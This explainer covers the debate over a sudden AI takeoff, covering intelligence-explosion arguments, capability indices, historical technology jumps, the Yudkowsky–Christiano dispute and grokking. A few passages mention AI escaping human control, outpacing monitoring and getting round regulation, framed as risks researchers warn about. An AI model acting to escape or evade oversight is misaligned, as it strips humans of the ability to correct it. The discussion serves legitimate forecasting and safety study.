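# Could AI progress suddenly jump and replace human-led discovery?

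## What a sudden transition in AI would be

A sudden transition in artificial intelligence (AI) is a hypothetical change, lasting months or less, after which AI systems rather than people would lead discovery, including research on AI itself. Some writers call it the singularity, and others speak of an intelligence explosion, an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. The idea is about sixty years old, but in 2026 the heads of leading AI companies began to describe it as near or already under way. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* collected their statements. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Elon Musk has said much the same since January. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the world is in the "foothills of the singularity". Anthropic, whose chief executive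 Dario Amodei prefers the phrase "the AI exponential", said its Claude models already help to build their successors and could soon automate nearly all AI research and engineering. Axios added that people still choose the research goals, validate the results and oversee the computing infrastructure, so much of what these executives describe is still a forecast.

### Good's argument and the warning of September 2026

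The argument goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who published it in 1965. (*When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, dates the writing to 1964.) Good imagined a machine that surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design a better machine than people can, and the better machine could do the same again. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and that "the intelligence of man would be left far behind".

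Good's argument gives a reason to expect a next machine, but with no estimate of how much better that machine would be or how long it would take to build. Good's premises would still hold if each improvement were half the size of the last, and the gains would then soon become negligible. Good also starts from a machine that outdoes people at everything, while the present form of the claim requires only systems good enough at AI research to speed it up. CSET describes some observers who see today's tools as the early stages of Good's feedback loop, and others who see them as closer to the switch from paper to spreadsheets.

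The most prominent recent warning that automating AI research and development could set off an intelligence explosion came on 28 September 2026, in *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (Chan, Winter, Barto and colleagues, 2026). The paper's 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who did much of the founding work on modern neural networks; Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic; and Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer. They wrote in a personal capacity, according to *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026).

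They wrote that an intelligence explosion could bring medical cures forward by years, but that AI might also outpace society's ability to adapt, escape human control or weaken the checks on those who hold power. They asked governments to find out how far companies have automated their research, to develop ways of slowing or stopping it, and to prepare society for the effects. Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, reported that the authors consider an explosion far from certain, since shortages of computing power, tasks that resist automation, diminishing returns or long training runs could each prevent it. The case for acting early is that "the window for action may close" once an explosion begins.

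The paper came out during a political fight. Two weeks earlier, President Trump had attacked Amodei and other executives who wanted regulation (Edelson, 2026, *Battle over AI escalates and Trump attacks those demanding restrictions*). On 3 October, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Axios that AI laboratories must own their risks, and said the United States would propose an AI incident warning system with China (Stan, 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*). The paper does contain proposals, whether or not Bessent had it in mind. Hinton posted the same day that the idea of an explosion is old, but that many frontier researchers had only recently come to believe it could happen soon. *"AI Godfather" Hinton's First RSI Paper* (Dong, 2026) reported the post for Chinese readers. In South Korea, *The Age When AI Develops AI* (Jeong, 2026) reported a remark by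 Hinton's co-author Dawn Song, of Berkeley and Meta, that people can no longer monitor the work of AI agents without AI's help.

By November there was a recognisable debate about an intelligence explosion, which the economics writer Noah Smith summarised in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026). He put the writer Ramez Naam and the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas among the doubters. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel took the prospect more seriously. Smith doubts that the safety debate should centre on the explosion. Naam sees no sign yet that AI progress has accelerated. Garicano and Imas accept that it has, but doubt there will be an explosion because each unit of progress has cost more than the last.

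### A jump, a feedback loop and a change of leadership

Doubters can disagree in this way because the claim combines three events that need not happen together. The first is a discontinuity, in which some measure of AI lands well above its earlier trend. The second is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones. The third is a change in who leads research, with machines choosing the questions, planning the work and judging the results. People often call all this a "phase change", meaning a shift to a different regime once some threshold is passed. They use the term both for abrupt learning inside a single model and for the change in who does research.

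A jump in AI progress requires neither a feedback loop nor AI replacing human-led discovery. If human researchers find a much better training method, the next model may score far above the trend, after which progress resumes at its old pace. Something similar happened in 2024, although progress sped up rather than making a single leap. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the best score on its capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without the reasoning feature that arrived that month. Nobody credits that speed-up to AI systems doing research. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, pointed out that AI agents at the time were not good enough to have caused it.

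Feedback can also run for years without a jump. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives the example of researchers using AI to find better algorithms for training neural networks as early as 2016. It also shows that a vertical rise depends on the generation time, which is the time needed to get from one AI system to the better one it helped build. If that time stays fixed, growth can be very fast but never becomes infinite at a finite date, however quickly the improvements themselves grow. Growth can become infinite at a finite date if the generation time shrinks towards zero. If the first generation took twelve months and each later one took half as long as the one before, the total, 12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 and so on, would never exceed 24 months. An unlimited number of generations would then fit into two years, and progress would go vertical even if each added only the same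 fixed amount. Real training runs could not keep halving in length for ever, but the example shows that predicting a vertical rise requires an assumption about how quickly generations shorten, as well as the assumption that AI improves AI.

Forethought, a research organisation, has put forward the modern version of Good's claim. It argues that once AI can fully automate AI research, software improvements could plausibly make progress faster and faster, even without more hardware. This feedback is called a software-driven intelligence explosion, and it presupposes that machines have already taken over the research.

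Machines could take the lead in research without an explosion in progress. Suppose measured ability keeps rising at a constant rate until models are better than people at choosing and judging research. Models would then take the lead without any jump in measured ability. The takeover need not speed up progress either. If new ideas become harder to find as fast as the number of machine researchers grows, full automation only keeps progress at its old rate. AI could also improve itself in a loop, perhaps quickly, while people still set the goals, which is roughly the position Axios described in 2026.

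### How developers build frontier models

Whether a jump has happened depends on what one measures, and the measures are hard to understand without knowing roughly how developers build the models. A frontier model, one of the most capable AI models at a given time, is a neural network, a mathematical function with an enormous number of adjustable values called parameters. In the first stage of training, pretraining, the network predicts the next fragment of a text, and the developer measures the error and shifts every parameter slightly to reduce it, repeating this over trillions of fragments. Further training then turns the predictor into a useful assistant. Much of it is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. This works best on verifiable tasks, whose answers a computer can check quickly and reliably, such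 as writing formal proofs or code that comes with tests. The reasoning models that OpenAI introduced in September 2024, o1-preview and o1-mini, rely heavily on this method and work through a problem at length before they answer.

Scaling means training a bigger network on more data with more computation. Prediction error falls fairly smoothly as these grow, but each further reduction of the same size requires multiplying the computation. Better algorithms reach the same result with fewer resources. Effective compute is training computation multiplied by the efficiency gains from better algorithms. A developer who uses four times the computation, with methods three times as efficient, raises effective compute twelvefold. Because effective compute measures what goes into a model rather than what the model can do, a leap in it could yield a modest gain in ability, and a steady rise could carry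 a model past some practical threshold.

### Benchmarks, the ECI and time horizons

Output is harder to measure. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a score, usually the share that a model gets right. Each benchmark can only be used to compare models within a limited range of ability, because models below that range all score near zero and models above it all score near 100%.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is an attempt to get round this. Epoch AI combines scores from 41 benchmarks into a single scale, using models that have taken several of the same tests to work out how hard each test is. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model has a capability C, which is its ECI. Each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, and the expected score is

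1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The steeper the slope, the faster the score changes around that point. Epoch AI fixes the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and 150 to GPT-5 (August 2025), so the zero is arbitrary and only differences are meaningful. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, used the scale to estimate how fast algorithms improve and proposed using it to detect the kind of rapid acceleration that automated AI research might cause.

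A time horizon measures an AI model's ability by how long tasks take people. METR's version uses tasks that skilled people have completed while being timed. Testers then run a model on the same tasks and find the task length, in human time, at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds on about half the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. It may finish them much faster than a person would, and it may fail at some tasks that take a person ten minutes.

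### The size of a jump

The size of a sudden jump, or discontinuity, is usually measured by the number of years the same progress would have taken at the old rate. This number is the gain divided by the earlier yearly rate, and it allows comparisons between jumps measured in different units.

A recent example comes from the ECI. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*), and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gave Fable 5.2 a score of 174, against the previous record of 169, set by Astra. At 14 points a year, that five-point gain is a little over four months of progress.

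Those four months of progress took 67 days. The old rate would have produced about two and a half points in that time, so the unexpected gain was another two and a half points, or about two months of progress.

That is a small discontinuity, if it is one at all. Epoch AI's 90% intervals for several earlier reasoning models are roughly three to five points wide, which is more than the whole surprise. Lee recorded in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Epoch AI had first scored Astra at 166. From that figure, the step to 174 would be eight points, or nearly seven months, so a three-point revision changes the answer by more than two months. Bogaart and colleagues placed Fable 5.2 above the trend for reasoning models before Astra and noted that AI's contributions to research could be speeding up progress, but they called the score "just one data point".

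The choice of baseline matters as much. Models without reasoning improved by 6 points a year, and at that rate the same five points equal ten months of progress. So anyone who reports a jump in years has also chosen, openly or not, which past period counts as normal.

### How a measure can create or hide a jump

Steady AI progress can look like a sudden jump on a benchmark with a steep slope, where scores climb quickly over a narrow range of capability. Epoch AI compares two tests of equal difficulty: WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. As a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) goes from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. Climbing from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI. At 14 ECI points a year, that climb takes two and a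 half years on WeirdML and eleven months on ARC-AGI.

A combined index errs the other way, because averaging across fields can hide a jump in one of them. Astra's first overall score of 166 was two points above the next best model, less than two months of progress, even though OpenAI greeted the release with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work. In Lee's breakdown by field, Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, three points behind Anthropic's older Claude Fable 5.1.

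The size and date of the 2024 speed-up also depend on the measure. On the ECI, Epoch AI found that the pace nearly doubled in April, from about 8 points a year to about 15. On METR's time horizon, it found a 40% acceleration in October. Both measures are weighted towards tasks that a computer can check, and Epoch AI cautioned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks with harder-to-verify answers. Theட result also depends on whose models are plotted. In nostalgebraist's reading, the industry-wide acceleration of 2024 came from OpenAI's models, while Anthropic's did not accelerate in a similar way until late 2025, when their pace roughly doubled.

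None of these scales directly measures who leads research, or even who does ordinary office work well. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, not even the two models at the top of its index.

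## How often other technologies have jumped ahead of their trend

Gains in ships, bridges and bombs can also be measured in years of earlier progress, the unit in which Fable 5.2's gain came to a little over four months. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, used this measure to find out how often technologies have jumped ahead of their trends. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the strength of explosives.

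### AI Impacts' search for past jumps

The researchers began with about ninety suggestions. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* lists their sources as questions on Facebook and Quora, a cash bounty, private conversations and image searches for steep graphs. The researchers then looked for measures that people might care about and that had historical data, and set many suggestions aside for lack of data.

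They calculated the size of each jump by working out how many years the new record would have taken at the earlier rate of progress, then subtracting the years that had actually passed. Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year. If an invention brings it to 800, that is 100 years of progress in 5, a jump of 95 years. Because the years that passed are subtracted, a century of no progress followed by a century's worth all at once does not count as a jump.

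AI Impacts recorded every jump of more than ten years and called those of a hundred or more "large". A researcher judged whether the earlier trend was clear enough for the break to be surprising, and if so called the jump "robust". Of the 38 trends, 20 had a jump of at least ten years and 15 had a large one. In all, 63 events produced 88 jumps, but most of the jumps were in data too patchy to extrapolate with confidence. Only ten events produced a jump that was both large and robust. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes all ten, along with famous inventions that stayed closer to trend.

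| Development | Measure | Jump, in years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Explosive power per unit of weight | About 7,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Pyramid of Djoser | Height of structures | More than 1,000 |
| Intercontinental missile | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
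| SS Great Eastern | Ship size | About 400 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | 351 |
| Paris Gun (First World War) | Altitude reached | 227 |
| YBa2Cu3O7, a ceramic | Warmest superconductor | 140 |
| George Washington Bridge | Longest bridge span | More than 100 |
| Whitney's cotton gin | Cotton cleaned per worker per day | 10 to 25, not robust |
| Penicillin | US syphilis deaths | Under 10 |
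| AlexNet, a 2012 neural network | Image-recognition errors | Under 10 |
| Chess programs | Playing strength | Under 10 |

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had a large, robust jump. AI Impacts picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so it treats its figures as a loose upper bound on the chance that an ordinary technology will have one.

These jumps are also hard to turn into a forecast because their rate can be measured per year or per record. Large, robust jumps came at an average rate of about 0.1% per trend per year, or 1% a decade, and made up 1.4% of new data points. The two rates nearly agree for a field that sets one record a decade, but in a field that sets ten a year, 1.4% per record would mean a 13% chance of a jump every year. AI sets records often, so the forecast depends heavily on which rate one uses. The 13% figure is probably too high, since frequent records tend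 to be small steps.

The hundred-year threshold is also too high for AI. At 14 ECI points a year, even a ten-year jump would be 140 points, 28 times the gap between Fable 5.2 and the previous record. AI Impacts doesn't count the most surprising chess program as a jump because it was four or five years ahead of trend, but five years of progress arriving at once in today's language models would feel like a large jump.

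How far a technology jumped ahead of its trend also depends on the curve fitted to the earlier data. The Great Eastern, a Victorian steamship about five times as heavy as any before it, was some 400 years early if ship size grows linearly or exponentially. But the Royal Navy's biggest warships had been growing along something closer to a hyperbola, on which size becomes infinite in the late 1860s. Against that curve, the Great Eastern was only 11 or 13 years early. The hyperbola fit the earlier data better than the other curves but gave a worse forecast. The Great Eastern lost money, and on many measures nobody built a larger ship for about forty years.

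Jumps tended to come with lasting changes of pace. Grace counted 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply at some point, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors, for instance, rose by 0.41 kelvin a year before the 1987 jump and by 5.7 kelvin a year afterwards. Grace calls the pattern a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump is a reason to expect progress to stay fast rather than return to the old rate.

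### Nuclear weapons and penicillin

The atomic bomb is the example of a real jump that both sides of the AI debate accept. Explosives are usually compared by relative effectiveness, the number of tons of TNT needed to match one ton of the explosive. Chemical explosives went from roughly 0.5 to 2 over about a thousand years. The Nagasaki bomb scored about 4,500. It weighed less than five tons and, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated explosive power of nuclear weapons deliverable in first strike* (2026), released as much energy as 21,000 tons of TNT.

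Going from 0.5 to 2 takes two doublings, and going from 2 to 4,500 takes about eleven more. At two doublings per thousand years, those eleven would take between five and six thousand years. The more exact calculation in AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* gives about 7,000 years, or over 3,000 with a different earlier trend.

No half-strength atomic bombs came first because a nuclear explosion has a physical threshold. When a uranium or plutonium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons that can split other nuclei. Below a certain amount of material, called the critical mass, too many neutrons escape and the reaction dies out, so a tenth of that amount produces no explosion, not even a small one. Above the critical mass, each split causes more than one further split on average, and the reaction multiplies until the material blows itself apart.

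The jump in explosive power was so large because fission draws on the forces inside the nucleus, which are far stronger than the bonds between atoms that chemical explosives rearrange. As AI Impacts points out, the threshold does not explain the jump's size. A chain reaction that released only chemical amounts of energy would also have had a threshold, but it would not have produced such a jump.

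The timing had other causes. The United States tried to build the bomb almost as soon as it realised that one was feasible. The discovery therefore seems to have come after a bomb was already worth its enormous cost, according to AI Impacts' *What’s up with nuclear weapons?* The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. A commenter on *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* adds that people who credit the suddenness entirely to critical mass forget that much of the technical progress lay in producing enough uranium and plutonium.

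The jump disappears when the measure is cost. In 2014 dollars, TNT cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920. An early atomic bomb cost about $16,800 for the same explosive energy, counting only the cost of building one more bomb, or $111,000 with the cost of the whole project spread over the first nine. These estimates are rough, and the TNT figure leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb, but they show no clear gain. One explanation, from AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, is that people search hardest for improvements in whatever they care about most, and usually find plenty of small ones. The wider data fit this explanation. Trends in product features, such as the size of a ship, had 4.6 jumps on average, compared with 0.7 for trends in all other measures. A jump in a benchmark score is therefore weaker evidence of a real break than a jump in what a given sum of money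 can buy.

Penicillin changed medicine, but AI Impacts found no jump of even ten years in US syphilis cases or deaths. The fastest fall in deaths began slightly before penicillin could have been in wide use. Syphilis treatment was already improving rapidly when penicillin arrived. The previous drug, which had replaced mercury, seems to have worked nearly as well in patients who took it, though it was terrible to take. Some doctors had also been deliberately infecting patients with malaria as a treatment. AI Impacts looked only at syphilis, so penicillin may have caused a jump in the treatment of some other infection.

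### Four arguments for a jump near human-level AI

History gives only a starting rate, and AI may be more prone to jumps than other technologies. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reviews the reasons people give for expecting this and finds none convincing, though it calls the question open. At the time, AI Impacts had confirmed only about five jumps of more than ten years' progress and thought the starting rate "extremely low". The full search found more jumps than Grace had expected, so slightly weaker arguments would now be enough to justify expecting a jump in AI.

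People most often cite the gap between humans and apes. A human brain is only three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's, and the two species separated recently by evolutionary standards, yet only humans can build nuclear reactors. Perhaps a modest change to an AI system could make as large a difference. AI Impacts replies that evolution selected apes for survival and reproduction, not for physics, so their inability to do physics tells us little about a technology whose makers want it to be useful. Much of the human advantage may also come from groups rather than individual brains. Pope notes in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that people pass on what they learn, while what other animals learn dies with them. Language models already train on what people have written down, so they cannot gain that advantage a second time.

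The comparison shows that such a leap is possible, but not that AI will develop in the same way. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who expects a sharp break, stresses that brains selected for chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals turned out to be capable of nuclear engineering. A commenter on Richard Ngo's *Continuing the takeoffs debate* grants that there were probably simple changes that let apes accumulate culture. The disagreement is over whether AI developers would overlook similar changes for long.

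AI progress could also jump if intelligence rests on one simple algorithm, since whoever finds that missing insight might gain a great deal at once. But people have invented many simple things, and large jumps are still rare. AI Impacts would want evidence that intelligence is unusually simple and that simple inventions tend to cause jumps. The reasoning models of 2024 came from something like a new insight, and they sped up progress rather than causing one large jump.

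Finding a good AI design takes more computation than training it, and training takes more than running it. The hardware argument is that whoever finds one will therefore have enough chips to run a vast number of copies immediately. This surplus of hardware could enlarge a jump that had another cause, but it wouldn't cause one by itself, because the chips will already be running something slightly worse. Similarly, a better audio player can spread to millions of computers in a week, but each of them already had an audio player.

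Thresholds in usefulness make a better case for sudden jumps. Steady improvement in boats does nothing for trade with the next island until a boat can reach it. AI Impacts replies that if a gun became a hundred times as valuable on reaching a certain bullet speed, makers would spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to get there. Bullet speed might then jump, but the gun's value after costs would not. This argument is good where investors see the threshold coming, but it applies only to measures that account for cost.

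The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic shows how other measures can jump while the underlying technology improves gradually. The Wright brothers' 1903 aircraft flew at about 30 miles an hour. With enough range to cross the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of the fastest ships. Aircraft did not have that range until 1919, and by then they crossed about four times as fast as the best liner. Sixteen years of gradual progress therefore appeared in the record for Atlantic crossings all at once. Anyone following the speed and range of aircraft could have predicted the jump.

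AI research may contain a threshold of this kind. To replace a person, a machine must be good enough at every skill the job requires, and by the time its weakest skill is good enough, others will be far above human level. People can usually use the machine's stronger skills before then, as drivers do with computer navigation, but its speed is harder to use early. A model that writes a program in minutes saves little time if a person must spend a day checking it, and its full speed appears only when the checking can stop. AI Impacts replies that tasks and people vary widely, so machines will overtake people on one task after another. That makes one large jump in research less likely but still allows many small ones.

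### The dispute between Yudkowsky, Hanson and Christiano

Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts a 2008 blog debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson expected AI to arrive the way farming and industry did, over decades or centuries, with gears leading to steam engines and steam engines to railways. Yudkowsky thought one system might improve itself and leave everyone else behind.

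Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, later defended a much faster form of gradual change. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) argues that before anyone builds a very powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that has almost as large an effect. It defines a "slow takeoff" as one in which world output doubles over some complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Growth of 3% a year doubles output in about 23 years. Doubling in four years requires 19% a year, which is faster than the world economy has ever grown, and doubling in one year requires 100%.

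AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* reports only two apparent exceptions to the pattern, both before 3000 BC. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, though it had never before doubled in 4,000 years or less. Something similar probably happened between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of farming, though the records are sparse. So farming, one of Hanson's models of gradual change, probably counts as a fast takeoff on Christiano's test.

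The test measures speed better than smoothness. A reply to *A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives the example of AI that can do everything people do and whose output triples each year. If human output is 1, world output first doubles within a year when AI output grows from 1 to 3, taking the total from 2 to 4. Four years before AI matched human output, it produced almost nothing and the total was about 1, so with a little ordinary growth, a four-year doubling has just finished. But if AI output grew tenfold each year, the first one-year doubling would start when AI produced only an eighth as much as people, taking the total from 1.125 to 2.25, and no four-year doubling would have come first. AI output follows a smooth exponential in both cases, so a fast result on the test would not prove that there had been a jump.

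In a written exchange with Christiano in 2021, Yudkowsky objected that economic output is the wrong thing to watch, because regulation and slow adoption could hold growth near 5% a year until an AI appeared that was powerful enough to get round them. His best reply is that, where there is feedback, a predecessor with nearly all of the same technology can have almost none of the effect. In a pile of uranium, for example, the reaction fades if each split causes 0.999 further splits, but keeps growing if each causes 1.001.

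Christiano's best reply is that competition makes large jumps less likely. Large surprises come easily in neglected fields, where one well-funded team can collect gains that nobody else has looked for. He thinks this happened in the board game Go, when Google's DeepMind took over from individual programmers and built AlphaGo. By the time AI can transform the world, he expects rivals to have spent enormous sums and taken the easy gains. He argues that before any system could improve itself beyond recognition in a day, an earlier one would have done so in a month. Yudkowsky doubts that the money will go to the right place, since most spending on transport went nowhere near the Wright brothers. The narrow gap between the two best models when Fable 5.2 came out fits Christiano's view better, but it doesn't rule out a jump from a neglected method elsewhere.

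The two men struggled to find a bet, because both expect AI to become steadily more useful for a while. They settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Christiano gave AI an 8% chance of winning a gold medal by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it more than 16%. Models from Google and OpenAI reached gold in 2025 by solving five of the six problems, so Yudkowsky's forecast was more accurate. But Christiano had written in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* that the result would be weak evidence about whether AI progress is continuous, because few people had invested in automated theorem proving. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) also cautions against drawing much from the result, because the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than anything it had solved by then.

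## Abilities that appear abruptly as models are trained or scaled

Yudkowsky and Christiano were arguing about the whole field of AI, but sudden changes are easier to study one ability at a time. Researchers have documented several in neural networks. Some resulted from how the researchers scored the models' performance. Others were real, but often followed gradual progress that nobody was measuring.

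### Smooth error and sudden abilities

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that prediction error fell smoothly as training computation grew more than ten-million-fold. In their fit, each tenfold increase in computation cuts the error by about 11%. Developers could therefore forecast a large model's error before training it, but they could not tell from the error what the model would be able to do.

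In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected dozens of abilities that larger models have and smaller ones lack, which they called emergent. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that models typically score no better than chance on these tasks up to a certain scale, and well above chance beyond it. On one set of arithmetic problems, scores for versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 stayed close to zero until the models reached 13 billion parameters, then jumped.

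Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, that many of the jumps came from all-or-nothing scoring. For example, a sum with a five-digit answer counts as right only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right 50% of the time will score 3% on such sums, rising to 33% at 80% per digit and 77% at 95%. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 partial credit for nearly correct answers, the jump in arithmetic became a steady improvement. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit.

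Later work found that scoring explains many of the jumps but not all. Du and colleagues, quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), compared models by their prediction error instead of their size. They found that some abilities appear only once the error falls to a tipping point, and that this tipping point remains even when scores give partial credit. Since the error falls predictably, a developer who knows the tipping point can estimate when a larger model will reach it, but no one can locate the tipping point until a model has passed it.

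Lu and colleagues, quoted in the same work, think the larger models had no truly new abilities, but combined memory and knowledge of language with a skill at picking up a task from a few examples in the prompt. Part of the remaining dispute is about how to define "emergent". *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, leaves open whether the term should cover an ability that jumps on a pass-or-fail test but improves smoothly on a finer-grained one.

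### Small gains on a 100-step task

People often need a whole task done correctly, so the all-or-nothing score may be the right one. A program may not run if one line is wrong, and a single false step makes a proof invalid. Suppose a task has 100 steps, a model is equally reliable at each, and any mistake ruins the result. If mistakes are independent, the chance of success is the reliability per step raised to the 100th power.

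| Reliability per step | Chance of completing all 100 steps |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 90% |

Per-step reliability rises by less than five percentage points from the top of the table to the bottom, but for someone who wants to hand over the whole task, the model goes from useless to fairly dependable.

The change can also come quickly at a steady pace of progress. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time and its error rate per step halves every year, its chance of completing a 100-step task rises from 0.6% to 8% after one year, 28% after two and 53% after three.

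The calculation is too pessimistic because real models can sometimes notice and correct their mistakes, but this ability adds another way for a jump to happen. A model that gets 5% of steps wrong and then fixes four out of five of those errors is in effect 99% reliable per step. Its success rate on the whole task rises from 0.6% to 37%, although it is no better at getting a step right the first time. A model that starts checking its work could therefore appear to improve abruptly on long tasks while hardly changing on short ones.

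### Grokking

Some abrupt learning does not depend on how models are scored. Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Grokking* (2022) that small networks could memorise their training examples, fail on everything else for a long time, and then start solving cases they had never seen. In one run, the network was almost perfect on its training examples within a thousand steps but took about a million steps to do as well on unseen ones.

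Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out what happened inside one such network in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). They taught it modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, so 9 plus 5 is 2 on a 12-hour clock. Their clock had 113 hours, which gives 12,769 possible sums. They trained the network on 30% of the sums and tested it on the rest. They also applied weight decay, which constantly pushes the network's parameters toward zero during training.

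For roughly the first 1,400 steps, the network memorised. It learned the answers to its training sums and was hopeless at the others.

Over the next 8,000 steps, the scores barely changed, but a circuit was forming inside the network. A circuit is a group of parameters that together carry out some procedure. This one turns each number into an angle, like the position of a clock hand, and adds the angles. It does this on five clocks at once, whose hands move at different speeds. For the sum of a and b, each possible answer c gets a score of roughly

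Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113),

where k is the speed of the hand and the sum runs over the five speeds. Every term is at its maximum when c is the right answer. On a single clock, a wrong answer can score almost as well as the right one, but no wrong answer does well on all five.

Between about step 9,400 and step 14,000, weight decay removed the memorised answers. Weight decay favours the clock circuit because it does the same job with smaller parameters. The memorised answers had been interfering with the network's answers to unseen sums, so the test score rose sharply once they were gone.

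Nanda and colleagues tracked the hidden progress by taking copies of the network saved during training and deleting everything except the five clocks. The error of what remained began to fall well before the ordinary test score moved. They could do this only because they already knew what the finished circuit looked like. Anyone watching the network for the first time would have seen the test score barely change for thousands of steps and then suddenly improve.

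Nanda's network learned one task from a few thousand examples, which it saw repeatedly, whereas a frontier model learns a vast number of skills from trillions of fragments of text, most of which it sees only a few times. If the model learns each skill abruptly but at a different time, its overall performance can still improve smoothly. Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) that the smooth fall in prediction error consists of many small, abrupt improvements.

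Whole language models do change abruptly at least once. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), by Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic, describes circuits that form early in training. These circuits find an earlier appearance of the current word and predict that whatever followed it then will follow it again. Within a short stretch of training, the models become much better at using what came earlier in a text, and the curve of prediction error visibly bends because this skill helps with predicting almost any text. An equally general skill that helped with almost every research task might cause a similar jump, but neither study gives a reason to think that such a skill exists.

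### The MIT study of workplace tasks

METR's time horizon data suggested that models might gain useful abilities in surges. In that data, success rates fall steeply as tasks get longer, so a modest improvement can take a model from nearly always failing at tasks of a given length to nearly always succeeding. MIT FutureTech warned in *New MIT research overturns prior view* (April 2026) that workers could be taken by surprise if the whole economy followed this pattern.

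Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, looked for abrupt gains in ordinary work. They took tasks from a US Department of Labor catalogue of job tasks and kept those on which AI might save at least 10% of the time. GPT-5 then wrote a realistic, self-contained example of each task in about 150 words. For each example, five models from a pool of 41 released between June 2023 and August 2025 each wrote an answer. People with at least six months' experience of the job rated the answers from 1 to 9 without being told that AI had written them. A rating of 7 or more meant that a manager would accept the work without edits. The April version used more than 3,000 tasks and 17,000 ratings, according to MIT IDE, a research centre on the digital economy. By July the study had grown to 6,648 tasks and 60,845 ratings.

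Overall, 60% of the answers were good enough to use without edits, and 27% were better than an average worker's. The best models' success rate on 90-minute tasks rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% by the third quarter of 2025. Newer models improved by about the same amount on short tasks as on long ones, which is what "rising tide" in the title refers to.

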